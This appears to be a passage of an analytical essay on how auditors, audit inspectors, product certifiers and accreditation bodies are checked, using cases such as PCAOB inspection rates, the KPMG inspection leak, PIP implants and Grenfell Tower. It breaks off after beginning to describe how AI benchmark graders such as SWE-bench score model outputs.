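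Restatement counts include only the errors that somebody later found. Suppose two audit firms each approve ten materially wrong sets of accounts. New managers, regulators and journalists uncover five of the first firm's errors and two of the second's, so the first firm has more restatements although both missed the same number of errors. An audit firm can also affect its own count, because it usually audits the same company the following year, and admitting last year's mistake would add a restatement to its record.

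Abnormal accruals are a way to look for problems that never lead to a restatement. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales on credit, less costs such as estimated bad debts. Managers who want to flatter their results can do it here, because accruals depend on judgement. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals ought to be and treat the remainder as suspicious. In the model that Jennifer Jones proposed in 1991,

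accruals / *A* = *a*(1 / *A*) + *b*(change in sales / *A*) + *c*(plant and equipment / *A*) + *e*,

where *A* is the company's total assets at the start of the year. In the version most researchers now use, they estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from companies in the same industry and year. The error term *e* is the abnormal accrual. If a company has assets of $100 million and the model predicts accruals of $4 million, but the company reports $7 million, its abnormal accruals are 3% of assets.

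Researchers can calculate this number for almost any listed company in any year, which explains much of its popularity. But the extra $3 million might be invented profit or a large order that the company shipped in December, and the model cannot separate the two. Even if the profit is invented, the number describes the company's accounts rather than the audit, so the researcher has to infer that a better auditor would have objected.

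Researchers can partly check auditors' judgments about companies in financial trouble against what happens to those companies. American auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business for up to a year, and if there is, they must say so in a going-concern opinion. Suppose two auditors each have 100 distressed clients, ten of which fail within the year. The first auditor warns about 20 clients, including seven of those that fail, and the second warns about 60, including nine. The first has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, compared with 90% and 57% for the second. A researcher who only counted warnings, as a sign of independence, would rank the second auditor far higher.

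However, a company's survival does not prove that the auditor's warning was wrong. If the company had a one-in-three chance of failing, the auditor was right to have doubts even though it survived. A warning can also cause the failure it predicted by scaring off lenders. The proxy also provides no information about an auditor's work at healthy companies, where going-concern questions seldom arise.

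Audit fees measure what goes into an audit. Auditors who work more hours generally charge more, so a high fee may indicate a thorough audit, but it may equally reflect inefficiency or a premium for the risk that investors will sue. A high fee also means the auditor loses more income if the client leaves, so it can suggest that the auditor is less likely to report a problem as well as more likely to find one. Researchers try to adjust for the client's size, complexity and risk, but the part of the fee these factors don't explain is as ambiguous as an abnormal accrual.

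DeFond and Zhang concluded that no single proxy gives a complete picture and recommended using several of different kinds. This helps to the extent that the proxies are wrong for different reasons, but one factor can affect several of them. For example, fast growth alone can give a company unusual accruals, a high audit fee and a higher risk of restatement.

*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared fifteen academic measures with the judgements of people who had read the audit files. It used confidential data on individual audits from the audit firms' internal inspections and the PCAOB's. Three measures were associated with both sets of findings: restatements, audit fees, and whether the client had reported a profit just above zero, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the accounts to avoid reporting a loss. Abnormal accruals,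 which researchers often use, were not among the three.

The link with restatements also suggests that the faults inspectors find in audit work are related to errors in the accounts. But a proxy that does not match inspectors' findings is not necessarily a bad one, because inspectors mostly judge whether the auditor did the work properly, and they too make mistakes.

### Inside an inspection

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes how the regulator inspected 64 audits by one of the four largest firms. Most were for financial years ending in 2024. Inspectors chose 48 because they saw a higher risk of error or some other reason for concern, and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to look at topics such as work that Deloitte had sent to offshore service centres.

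Inspectors review only part of an audit, usually the most complex or riskiest areas. At Deloitte, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits. They use the auditor's papers and the company's published information, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. As a result, a Part I.A deficiency, the finding that an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, often does not show whether the accounts were wrong.

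Three of the 64 audits had such deficiencies. In one, at a consumer staples company, Deloitte did not identify and test any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in certain business units. At one unit, its sample for testing revenue was also too small. None of Deloitte's audits fell into the PCAOB's separate category for audits where an inspection leads the company to restate its accounts, or the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal controls.

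Inspectors target audits that are likely to have problems, so the deficiency rate they report is not an estimate for all of a firm's audits. For example, a firm might have 1,000 audits, 200 of them risky. If 20% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the firm's true rate is 8%. Inspectors who examine 48 risky audits and 12 random ones, and recognise every deficiency, will report a rate of about 18%. If they switch to 36 risky and 24 random audits the next year, the rate will drop to about 15% without any change in the firm's work.

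The randomly selected audits could provide a fairer estimate, but there are very few of them. Deloitte had 24 in 2024 and 2025, and none had a Part I.A deficiency. All of its Part I.A deficiencies in those years came from the risk-based selections. But even if 12% of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random selection of 24 would include no deficient ones about one time in twenty.

The PCAOB warns that its inspection results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms". The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit profession, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. People compare the results anyway. According to a press report reposted by CAalley, the PCAOB has encouraged this by promoting its deficiency rate as an indicator of audit quality.

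Because inspection results matter so much to audit firms, the firms have an incentive to manipulate them. KPMG had done badly in inspections and wanted to improve. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired, and one employee still at the PCAOB, helped them get the lists. The senior people then had colleagues review some of those audits and revise the working papers after KPMG had issued its opinions. In 2019, the SEC fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

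An inspector reading one of the revised files would have seen a better audit than the one investors had relied on. KPMG would have left the files it had no tip about unchanged, so a good inspection result would have been little evidence of their quality. KPMG learned of the leak from an internal source, and no comparison of deficiency rates had exposed it.

### From 20% to 8%

The latest results are much better than those of the two previous years. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

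| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| *Big Four combined* | *26%* | *20%* | *8%* |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Small differences between firms are weak evidence of a difference in audit quality. Deloitte had three deficient audits out of 64 in 2025 and KPMG had eight. If the two firms were equally good, a split of the eleven deficiencies at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five. The combined fall is too large to be due to chance, as George Kramer's calculation showed. A different mix of selections doesn't explain the fall at Deloitte either. Inspectors made 48 risk-based picks there in each year and found nine deficient audits in 2024 but three in 2025, though they may have changed their view of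 what was risky.

If inspectors never raise false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by their detection rate. Two quite different histories then produce the same published figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits missed per 100 inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits improved | 25% deficient, inspectors find 80% | 10% deficient, inspectors find 80% | 2 |
| Inspections weakened | 25% deficient, inspectors find 80% | 25% deficient, inspectors find 32% | 17 |

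The reported rate falls from 20% to 8% in both rows. A combination of the two changes could produce the same drop. For example, if the true rate fell to 16% and inspectors found half of the deficiencies, they would report 8%.

Inspectors may also have been too harsh before. Suppose 10% of audits were deficient in both years and inspectors caught 80% of those, but in 2024 they also wrote up about 13% of the sound audits. Out of every 100 audits, they would have reported eight that were deficient and twelve that were sound, a rate of 20%. If they then stopped writing up sound audits, the rate would fall to 8% and inspections would be more accurate. According to the report on CAalley, audit firms have privately argued that deficiency rates rose after the Covid pandemic partly because inspectors were identifying minor errors they would previously have let go.

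The firms credit their own efforts for the recent fall. Ernst & Young told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and people, and Deloitte pointed to continuous improvement and its use of AI. Both explanations are plausible, but they are weak evidence because the firms would probably have offered them even if inspections had become more lenient.

Kramer's doubts, in his September 2026 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, rest partly on trend lines. He calculated that the rate for 2025 would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, and 14% if the trend since 2023 had. Such estimates depend heavily on the starting year. The rate for the four firms was only 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). A straight line through all five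 years from 2020 to 2024 would give about 28% for 2025, which is plainly useless as a forecast. The longer series makes 8% look less extraordinary, but it does not explain why the rate rose and fell.

The timing is some evidence that the new board did not produce the whole improvement. In September 2025, George Botic, the PCAOB's acting chair, announced that early inspection results showed fewer flaws than in 2024, and he credited the firms' efforts (Bloomberg Government, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. However, the political pressure on the PCAOB had started earlier, and the board might still have removed findings after Botic spoke.

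Kramer suspects that the regulator was lenient with the largest and most influential firms. Other results only partly fit this. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%. The steepest drop, from 52% to 18%, was at American firms that belong to no global network but have more than 100 listed clients. Favouritism towards the Big Four would not explain that drop, although more lenient inspections overall might. At foreign firms in the global networks, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%.

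Other countries' regulators provide a rough comparison, because the same networks dominate auditing almost everywhere. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34% of the files it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Most of that improvement came in 2024, whereas the American rate fell most in 2025. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members every year about their inspections of the big networks. Findings have generally declined since the first survey in 2014, but Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* quotes IFIAR as reporting a one percent increase in 2025 and a "troubling trend" since 2022. IFIAR has asked the networks to find out why.

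These comparisons make a sudden worldwide improvement in the networks' methods unlikely. They do not rule out an improvement in the United States, especially because regulators choose files differently and disagree about what counts as a finding. When the PCAOB's staff published the full 2025 results in October 2026, Logothetis said, according to Jha, that the board was still working to identify the factors behind them. The board could test directly whether its standards had changed by asking the 2025 inspectors to grade some files from 2023 without showing them the earlier findings.

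### Who checks the inspectors

An audit firm can contest a finding at two stages before the public sees it. The firm first has 30 days to challenge a draft of the inspection report, and the board can then revise the findings. After the board issues the final report, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC may refuse, and if it agrees, it is supposed to overturn only findings that are arbitrary and capricious.

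If inspectors still found 80% of deficient audits but the board struck out 60% of their findings, the public would see 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the deficiencies, the same figure as in the table. The inspectors would be as competent as before, and the drop would come entirely from the board withholding findings. There is no evidence that the board did anything on this scale. Kramer thinks the board is somewhat more likely to have intervened than the SEC, because the PCAOB normally posts a redacted report while the SEC reviews a finding, and none appeared this time. He also points out that the firms are free to show their draft reports to clients' audit committees. A committee could then compare the draft with the published report to see whether findings had been removed.

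The SEC's routine oversight of the PCAOB mostly concerns matters other than the accuracy of its inspections. In its order on the PCAOB's 2026 budget, the SEC said that its staff had examined programmes, projects and cost estimates and met the board's staff, relying on the PCAOB's own representations and supporting documents. The SEC approved the budget on 22 January 2026, according to a statement by its chairman that Mondo Visione reproduced. Such a review can establish how much the inspections cost, but not how many deficiencies the inspectors missed.

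Even where the SEC has expertise, its commissioners disagree about how well it oversees the PCAOB. Peirce (2024), a commissioner who voted against the PCAOB's new quality-control standard for audit firms, complained that by approving the standard too hastily, the SEC had failed to perform the "external quality control function" that Congress gave it.

The board has meanwhile punished auditors less. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and the fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It had finished most of those cases before its chair, Erica Williams, lost her post in July 2025. The decline fits Kramer's picture of a softer regulator, but disciplinary cases depend on priorities and staffing as well as on what inspectors find. Inspections shrank less, with parts of 780 audits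 at 143 firms reviewed in 2025, down from more than 800 audits at 171 firms in 2024, according to PCAOB (2025).

In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis, the board's chair, calls changing how inspections work its top priority. He proposes using firms' internal assessments to find risky clients and accounts, and says the board might then inspect more audits. But Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes a plan to focus less on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control.

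There is a reasonable case for this, because a flaw in a firm's training or staffing can affect thousands of audits, and inspectors who look at 64 files may never see its consequences. The drawback is that inspectors lose direct evidence about how the audits turned out, which is the shift from work to systems that Power described. If the firms' own assessments guide the inspectors, a firm that overlooks some kind of risk may also lead the inspectors to overlook it. Comparing deficiency rates over time is already hard, and it will be harder when the new rates come from a different procedure.

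The same overhaul has removed an outside check on the largest firms. The quality-control standard, QC 1000, requires each firm to evaluate its own system. The version the PCAOB adopted in 2024 also required every firm with more than 100 listed clients to appoint at least one independent person to examine the judgements behind that evaluation. The PCAOB proposed amendments in June 2026 (PCAOB, 2026), and its board voted unanimously in September to adopt a version that dropped this requirement. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. The standard takes effect on 15 December.

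*PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Ho, 2026) reports that firms had complained they could not find qualified people for the reviewer's role. Logothetis added that the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove him, so the reviewer might prefer to keep the firm happy. He thought a real safeguard would need somebody independent to control the appointment and pay, which would be hard to arrange at a private firm. Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the PCAOB's investor advisory group, had argued in a July comment letter that some form of independent challenge was critical and that the board might have overstated the cost. The board had based its estimate on the pay of directors at the largest listed companies, whose responsibilities are much wider.

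The weakness Logothetis identified is real, but it is not unique to this role. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, and Congress responded to that conflict of interest by creating a regulator for auditors rather than abolishing audits. Botic, who stayed on the board, voted for the amendments as a whole but would have preferred to keep the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 listed clients. He doubted that the cost would trouble firms of that size, or that anyone could estimate the costs and benefits with confidence. The benefit would have been limited in any case, because the reviewer's job was to question how a firm had graded its own quality-control system. The reviewer might have caught a firm grading itself too generously, but would not have measured how often its audit opinions were wrong.

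## How product certifiers are accredited and tested

Test laboratories are easier to score than auditors because an organiser can send copies of a sample with known properties to fifty laboratories and see how close each one's results come. Product certification therefore has a routine numerical measure of verifiers' errors, which auditing lacks, but it covers only the laboratories. At higher levels of the system, people check work by reading records, interviewing staff and watching others do their jobs.

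### One standard for each layer

Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, jointly publish the standards for every layer. ISO/IEC 17025 requires test and calibration laboratories to use suitable methods and competent staff, calibrate their equipment against references that trace back to national ones, and estimate the uncertainty of their results. They must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can.

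ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. To certify a kettle, for example, a certifier must gather evidence that it meets the relevant standard, usually from test reports and sometimes from a factory inspection. Someone who took no part in gathering the evidence then decides whether to issue the certificate. The certifier must also manage the conflict of interest that comes from charging the manufacturer.

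ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning an organisation's procedures for controlling something such as quality or safety. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. A management-system certificate does not certify the organisation's products, though people easily mistake it for a product certificate. A factory with excellent procedures for following its designs can still make dangerous kettles if the handle's design is unsafe.

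| Body | Standard | Who checks it | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Accreditation body | Records, staff competence, witnessed tests, measured results on test samples |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Accreditation body | Records, staff competence, certification files, some witnessed work |
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Accreditation body | Records, staff competence, witnessed audits |
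| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditation bodies | Records, staff competence, witnessed assessments, past decisions |

*The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how UKAS applies these standards in Britain. It is part of the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated a 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block. UKAS assessors visit each organisation every year, rarely without notice. Their policy is to cover each accredited activity at least once every four years. They look at technical work, management systems and staff training. They can examine only a sample, so the organisation must also audit itself, record its failures and report the serious ones to UKAS.

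### Accreditors who evaluate each other

Accreditation is worth more to an exporter if foreign buyers accept it, and Global ACI now runs a recognition arrangement for that purpose. Accreditation bodies join it for one activity at a time. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* (2026), the Czech accreditor has been a signatory for testing since 2000, for inspection since 2012 and for accrediting organisations that run proficiency tests since 2019.

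The merger of ILAC and IAF into Global ACI took about six years. Members of both endorsed the idea in Frankfurt in 2019 and approved the new organisation in October 2024, and it had 159 members a year later, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. After a meeting in April 2026, Global ACI paused the introduction of its new logo for certificates while it registers the trademark in its members' economies, according to *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) by NATA, the Australian accreditor.

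An accreditation body has to pass a peer evaluation to join the arrangement. Under the procedure in IAF/ILAC (2025), issued less than four months before Global ACI took over, the applicant must already have handled at least one accreditation case in every activity it wants the arrangement to cover. A team from other accreditation bodies then reads its documents, watches it carry out on-site assessments and studies how it makes decisions, according to *Peer evaluator*, a guide from IAAC, the association of accreditors in the Americas. Other people review the team's report before a separate group decides whether to admit the applicant.

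In a laboratory that tests kettles, an accreditation assessor watches a technician measure a kettle, and a peer evaluator watches the assessor. The evaluator may notice that the assessor forgot to ask about an overdue calibration. But she has no list of the laboratory's actual faults, so she cannot calculate what share of them the assessor found.

Every signatory must supply its fair share of evaluators, so the signatories evaluate one another in the kind of circle that Strulovici thought was open to collusion. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* calls the process rigorous, but the rules keep most of the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many were critical.

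### Scoring a laboratory

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material or device to many laboratories, each of which measures it and reports the result. The organiser converts each result into a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value, which the organiser treats as the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser accepts among competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory. Anything in between is a warning.

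Suppose the organiser sends out a device that leaks 0.50 milliamps, and σ is 0.04. A laboratory that reports 0.53 has a z-score of 0.03/0.04 = 0.75 and passes. A laboratory that reports 0.36 has a z-score of −0.14/0.04 = −3.5 and fails. If this second laboratory always reads 0.14 milliamps too low and the safety limit is 0.75, it will pass a kettle that leaks 0.85, because its meter will show 0.71.

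Both *X* and σ depend on the organiser's choices. For *X*, the organiser may use a value known from how it made the sample, pay a reference laboratory to measure the sample, or average the participants' results. An average hides any error that most participants share. National measurement institutes, which check their references against one another, provide a more reliable value. The choice of σ matters just as much. If the organiser set it to 0.10, the spread of results in a careless group, the laboratory that reported 0.36 would have a z-score of −1.4 and would pass. ISO/IEC 17043 sets rules for organisers, and accreditation bodies check that organisers follow them, so this measurement also relies on a verification chain.

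A single bad score is weak evidence that a laboratory is incompetent. If a competent laboratory's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about 5% of its scores will fall outside the satisfactory range. If it measures twenty independent quantities, it has about a 60% chance of at least one warning or failure. Good scores can also mislead, because laboratories usually know which sample is the test and can give it to their best technician. A blind test would prevent this.

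Proficiency testing measures how far a laboratory's results are from the truth, which is what users want to know about a laboratory. A certifier, by contrast, has to judge whether the one kettle in the test report represents the thousands that the factory will make, and whether the factory will keep to the design after the inspector leaves. No reference laboratory can supply an assigned value for either judgment. An accreditation body could give twenty certifiers the same file and compare their decisions, but it would learn their error rates only if it already knew what was wrong with the file, for instance because it had planted the faults. Sending twenty certifiers to the same factory would be harder still, because the factory could fix what the first one found before the second arrived.

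### Do inspectors agree?

Even when researchers do not know what an inspector should have found, they can test whether the inspector's report depends on things that should make no difference, such as who pays for the inspection or what time it starts. They have done this with large sets of factory and restaurant inspections.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. The paper compares audits of the same factory at different times, adjusting for the year, the size of the audit team and the number of previous audits. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have deliberately sent strict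 teams to the worst factories.

The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The count varied with the team and the payer:

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the customer | 0.6 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | nearly 0.5 more |
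| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added fewer. Postgraduate degrees made no detectable difference. Unannounced audits recorded slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Each effect is modest, but they can add up. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that an all-male team that includes a returning auditor and is paid by the factory would record about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the customer. The payment effect is the most troubling for certification, because manufacturers normally pay their certifiers. Recorded violations also fell with each visit, and the fourth audit recorded 2.8 fewer than the first. Some of that drop is probably real improvement, so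 the researchers had to adjust for it before comparing teams.

Short and colleagues treat a longer list of violations as a better audit. This is plausible, because auditors probably overlook real violations more often than they report false ones. But the data contain no independent record of what was wrong at each factory, so some of the extra violations could be false alarms. The study shows that different teams would report differently on the same factory, but not how much each team missed. Missed violations can be serious. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected standard for working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

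A restaurant inspector's schedule affects how many violations they cite. Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* examined records of 12,017 inspections of 3,399 establishments by 86 inspectors (Food Safety News, *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations*, 2018). Citations fell by 3.2% with each further inspection in a day (The Counter, *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*). At that rate, the fifth restaurant of the day would receive about 12% fewer citations than the first. Inspectors were also more lenient when a visit might make them work late.

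Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a restaurant with poor or worsening hygiene. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if schedules removed the effects of the working day and doubled the effect of the previous restaurant. Removing the working-day effects would make inspections more consistent, but doubling the other effect would deliberately make a restaurant's result depend more on conditions at the one inspected before it. That is worthwhile only if inspectors currently miss many real violations and the extra scrutiny produces few false ones. Food Safety News suggests that better scheduling could prevent 19 million illnesses a year in the United States, which also assumes that the extra citations would lead restaurants to fix hazards that make people ill.

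Changing inspectors seems to affect how many violations are reported in restaurants, as it does in factories. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones. This figure is unadjusted, so it is not directly comparable with the 4% difference that Short and colleagues found after adjustments. Rotating inspectors is still a cheap precaution, and comparing a new inspector's report with the previous one would give a certification body some idea of what its regular inspectors overlook.

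### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by 2010, when the French regulator inspected the factory and stopped sales. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, the European Union's term for a certifier that a national government has authorised to check products under EU law.

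The 1993 directive on medical devices required TÜV Rheinland to examine the implants' design file, audit PIP's quality system and return periodically to check that PIP was following it. The directive allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not routinely require them. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all by appointment. It never tested the implants or inspected PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before auditors came. A French court later sentenced him to prison for fraud.

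Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The conditions under which a patient could claim damages were left to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2020, however, the same German court accepted in a health insurer's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back for a new hearing.

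A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed that reversal in 2018. In 2021, the Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but only from September 2006. The case depended partly on whether its auditors should have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it.

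TÜV Rheinland certified a quality system, while the women cared about the gel in their implants. An auditor can correctly find that a company's written procedures specify medical gel, and the company can then buy something else. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices narrows this gap by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices.

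### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower spread mainly through aluminium cladding panels with a polyethylene core, which Arconic made and sold as Reynobond 55 PE. The insulation behind them included Celotex RS5000. Both products had certificates. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified the panels, and the Building Research Establishment (BRE) tested systems containing the insulation. UKAS had accredited both organisations.

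BRE began as a government agency and became a private company in 1997. It developed the large-scale fire test BS 8414, in which technicians set fire to a full-size section of wall. For many years it was the only British organisation able to run the test, so a proficiency test between British laboratories was impossible. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE did not carefully identify the materials that manufacturers delivered or check that the wall matched the drawings. Accurate temperature measurements would not have solved these problems. Celotex failed a test in February 2014 and passed in May after adding fire-resistant boards, which the test report did not mention. The Inquiry found that Phil Clark, who managed the test hall, had known about the boards and, after the first test, had advised Celotex on how to improve its system. He denied giving the advice. BRE had never trained him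 in what independence required.

The BBA certified Reynobond in January 2008. Installers could rivet the panels flat or fold them into trays called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell Tower. The cassettes had performed far worse in a French fire test in 2004, but Arconic gave the BBA fire results for riveted panels only, and the BBA did not ask for the cassette results. Its certificate did not distinguish between the two forms. In 2014, Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower to support using the panels there.

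The BBA checked another insulation product, Kingspan K15, even less. In 2008, without obtaining any test data on the product, it issued a certificate stating that K15 had achieved a fire rating called Class 0. At Kingspan's suggestion, the certificate also told designers to consult Kingspan before using K15 on buildings over 18 metres high, which left the manufacturer to vouch for its own product on the riskiest buildings. A second certifier, Local Authority Building Control (LABC), used wording supplied by Kingspan and Celotex. LABC admitted to the Inquiry that its approval scheme had at first failed in all respects for these two products. The Inquiry concluded that dishonest manufacturers had deceived both certifiers, but that sound procedures would have stopped them. It blamed the BBA's failures on a conflict between attracting customers and scrutinising them.

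Arconic disagrees. In a statement in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, it says that it did not conceal information from or mislead any certification body, and that its panels were safe to use as a building material.

UKAS should have had several chances to notice these problems. Under its own policy, it had to review the BBA's scheme for wall and cladding products at least once every four years, but it did so only once between 2008 and 2016. It planned to watch a BS 8414 test at BRE every year from 2011 to 2016, but watched only one, in 2016. If BRE had mishandled a fifth of its tests, an assessor who could recognise every mishandled test would have had an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong at one randomly chosen test, and a 26% chance across six. The true chances of seeing nothing wrong would have been higher, because BRE would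 almost always have known that an assessor was coming.

When UKAS assessors did look at the BBA's cladding work, they checked whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contract with the manufacturer. The contract for Reynobond listed "behaviour under fire" as a topic but gave no method for assessing it. An assessor could therefore confirm that the BBA had covered the topic without learning whether it had done so properly.

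After the fire, UKAS had strong reason to doubt the BBA's Reynobond certificate. Its assessors visited the BBA in July and August 2017 and reported that test data supported the certificate's statements, but they missed that the fire results covered only riveted panels. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, and UKAS's only review of the cladding scheme had included his work there. UKAS's rules allowed him to lead the assessment because he had left more than two years earlier. The Inquiry called his selection unwise and the assessment too lenient.

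In a later case, UKAS found faults at BRE but delayed pursuing them. In October 2020, Kingspan withdrew several BS 8414 reports because the material tested did not represent the product it was selling. UKAS learned of this five months later from the trade press. It sent its fire-testing specialist, John Leadbeater, to BRE, where he found no evidence of incorrect testing but found weak internal auditing and record-keeping. BRE objected to his report. UKAS replaced it with a milder version without consulting him, then withdrew that too, leaving the criticisms for the next routine assessment. Leadbeater carried out that assessment a few months later and made numerous adverse findings. In DeAngelo's terms, UKAS's handling of his first report was a failure of candour, unlike its visits to the BBA, which failed on competence.

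The Inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust". Its assessments depended on laboratories and certifiers reporting their own failures, and the BBA did not report a serious error in the K15 certificate when it learned of the error in 2014. UKAS also had little power because accreditation was voluntary. It could suspend or withdraw accreditation, but a certifier could in principle carry on without it.

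UKAS accepted during the Inquiry that its systems needed improvement. It has since changed its standard terms so that confidentiality no longer prevents it from disclosing fraud or a danger to safety. When the final report came out, UKAS said it had already applied important lessons in its assessments and would keep doing so. It did not quantify how much its assessments had improved. UKAS remains a full signatory to the international arrangement, under which other members accept its accredited certificates as equivalent to their own.

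The Inquiry wanted a more radical change. It recommended creating a single construction regulator, which would take over the certification of construction products from commercial bodies (The Construction Index, *Grenfell report recommends nationalising product certification*). In February 2025, the British government agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because it would then have a conflict of interest in overseeing its own work. In January 2026, the government moved the existing Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a separate body as a first step towards the new regulator.

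The government's objection is reasonable, but its decision leaves in place certifiers whose income comes from the manufacturers they judge. The Inquiry also recommended that each certificate from the new regulator include all the test results that support it, which would help regardless of who issues the certificates. If the BBA had done this in 2008, a designer who looked up Reynobond could have seen that the fire results covered riveted panels and that there were none for cassettes.

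## How the graders of AI tests are checked

An AI benchmark resembles a proficiency test for laboratories. The organiser gives every AI model the same tasks and scores the results against answers it treats as correct. But a laboratory reports a number, which anyone can compare with the assigned value, while an AI model may submit a computer program, a proof or an essay, which a grader has to judge correct or incorrect. The grader's mistakes can make the score wrong.

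### From an answer to a score

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks on which the grader marks the model's output as right. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script gives the answer one point or none. In SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bugs in open-source software, the model reads a bug report and writes a fix. The grader is a set of software tests that the model does not see. The fix must pass all of them, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that everything else still works.

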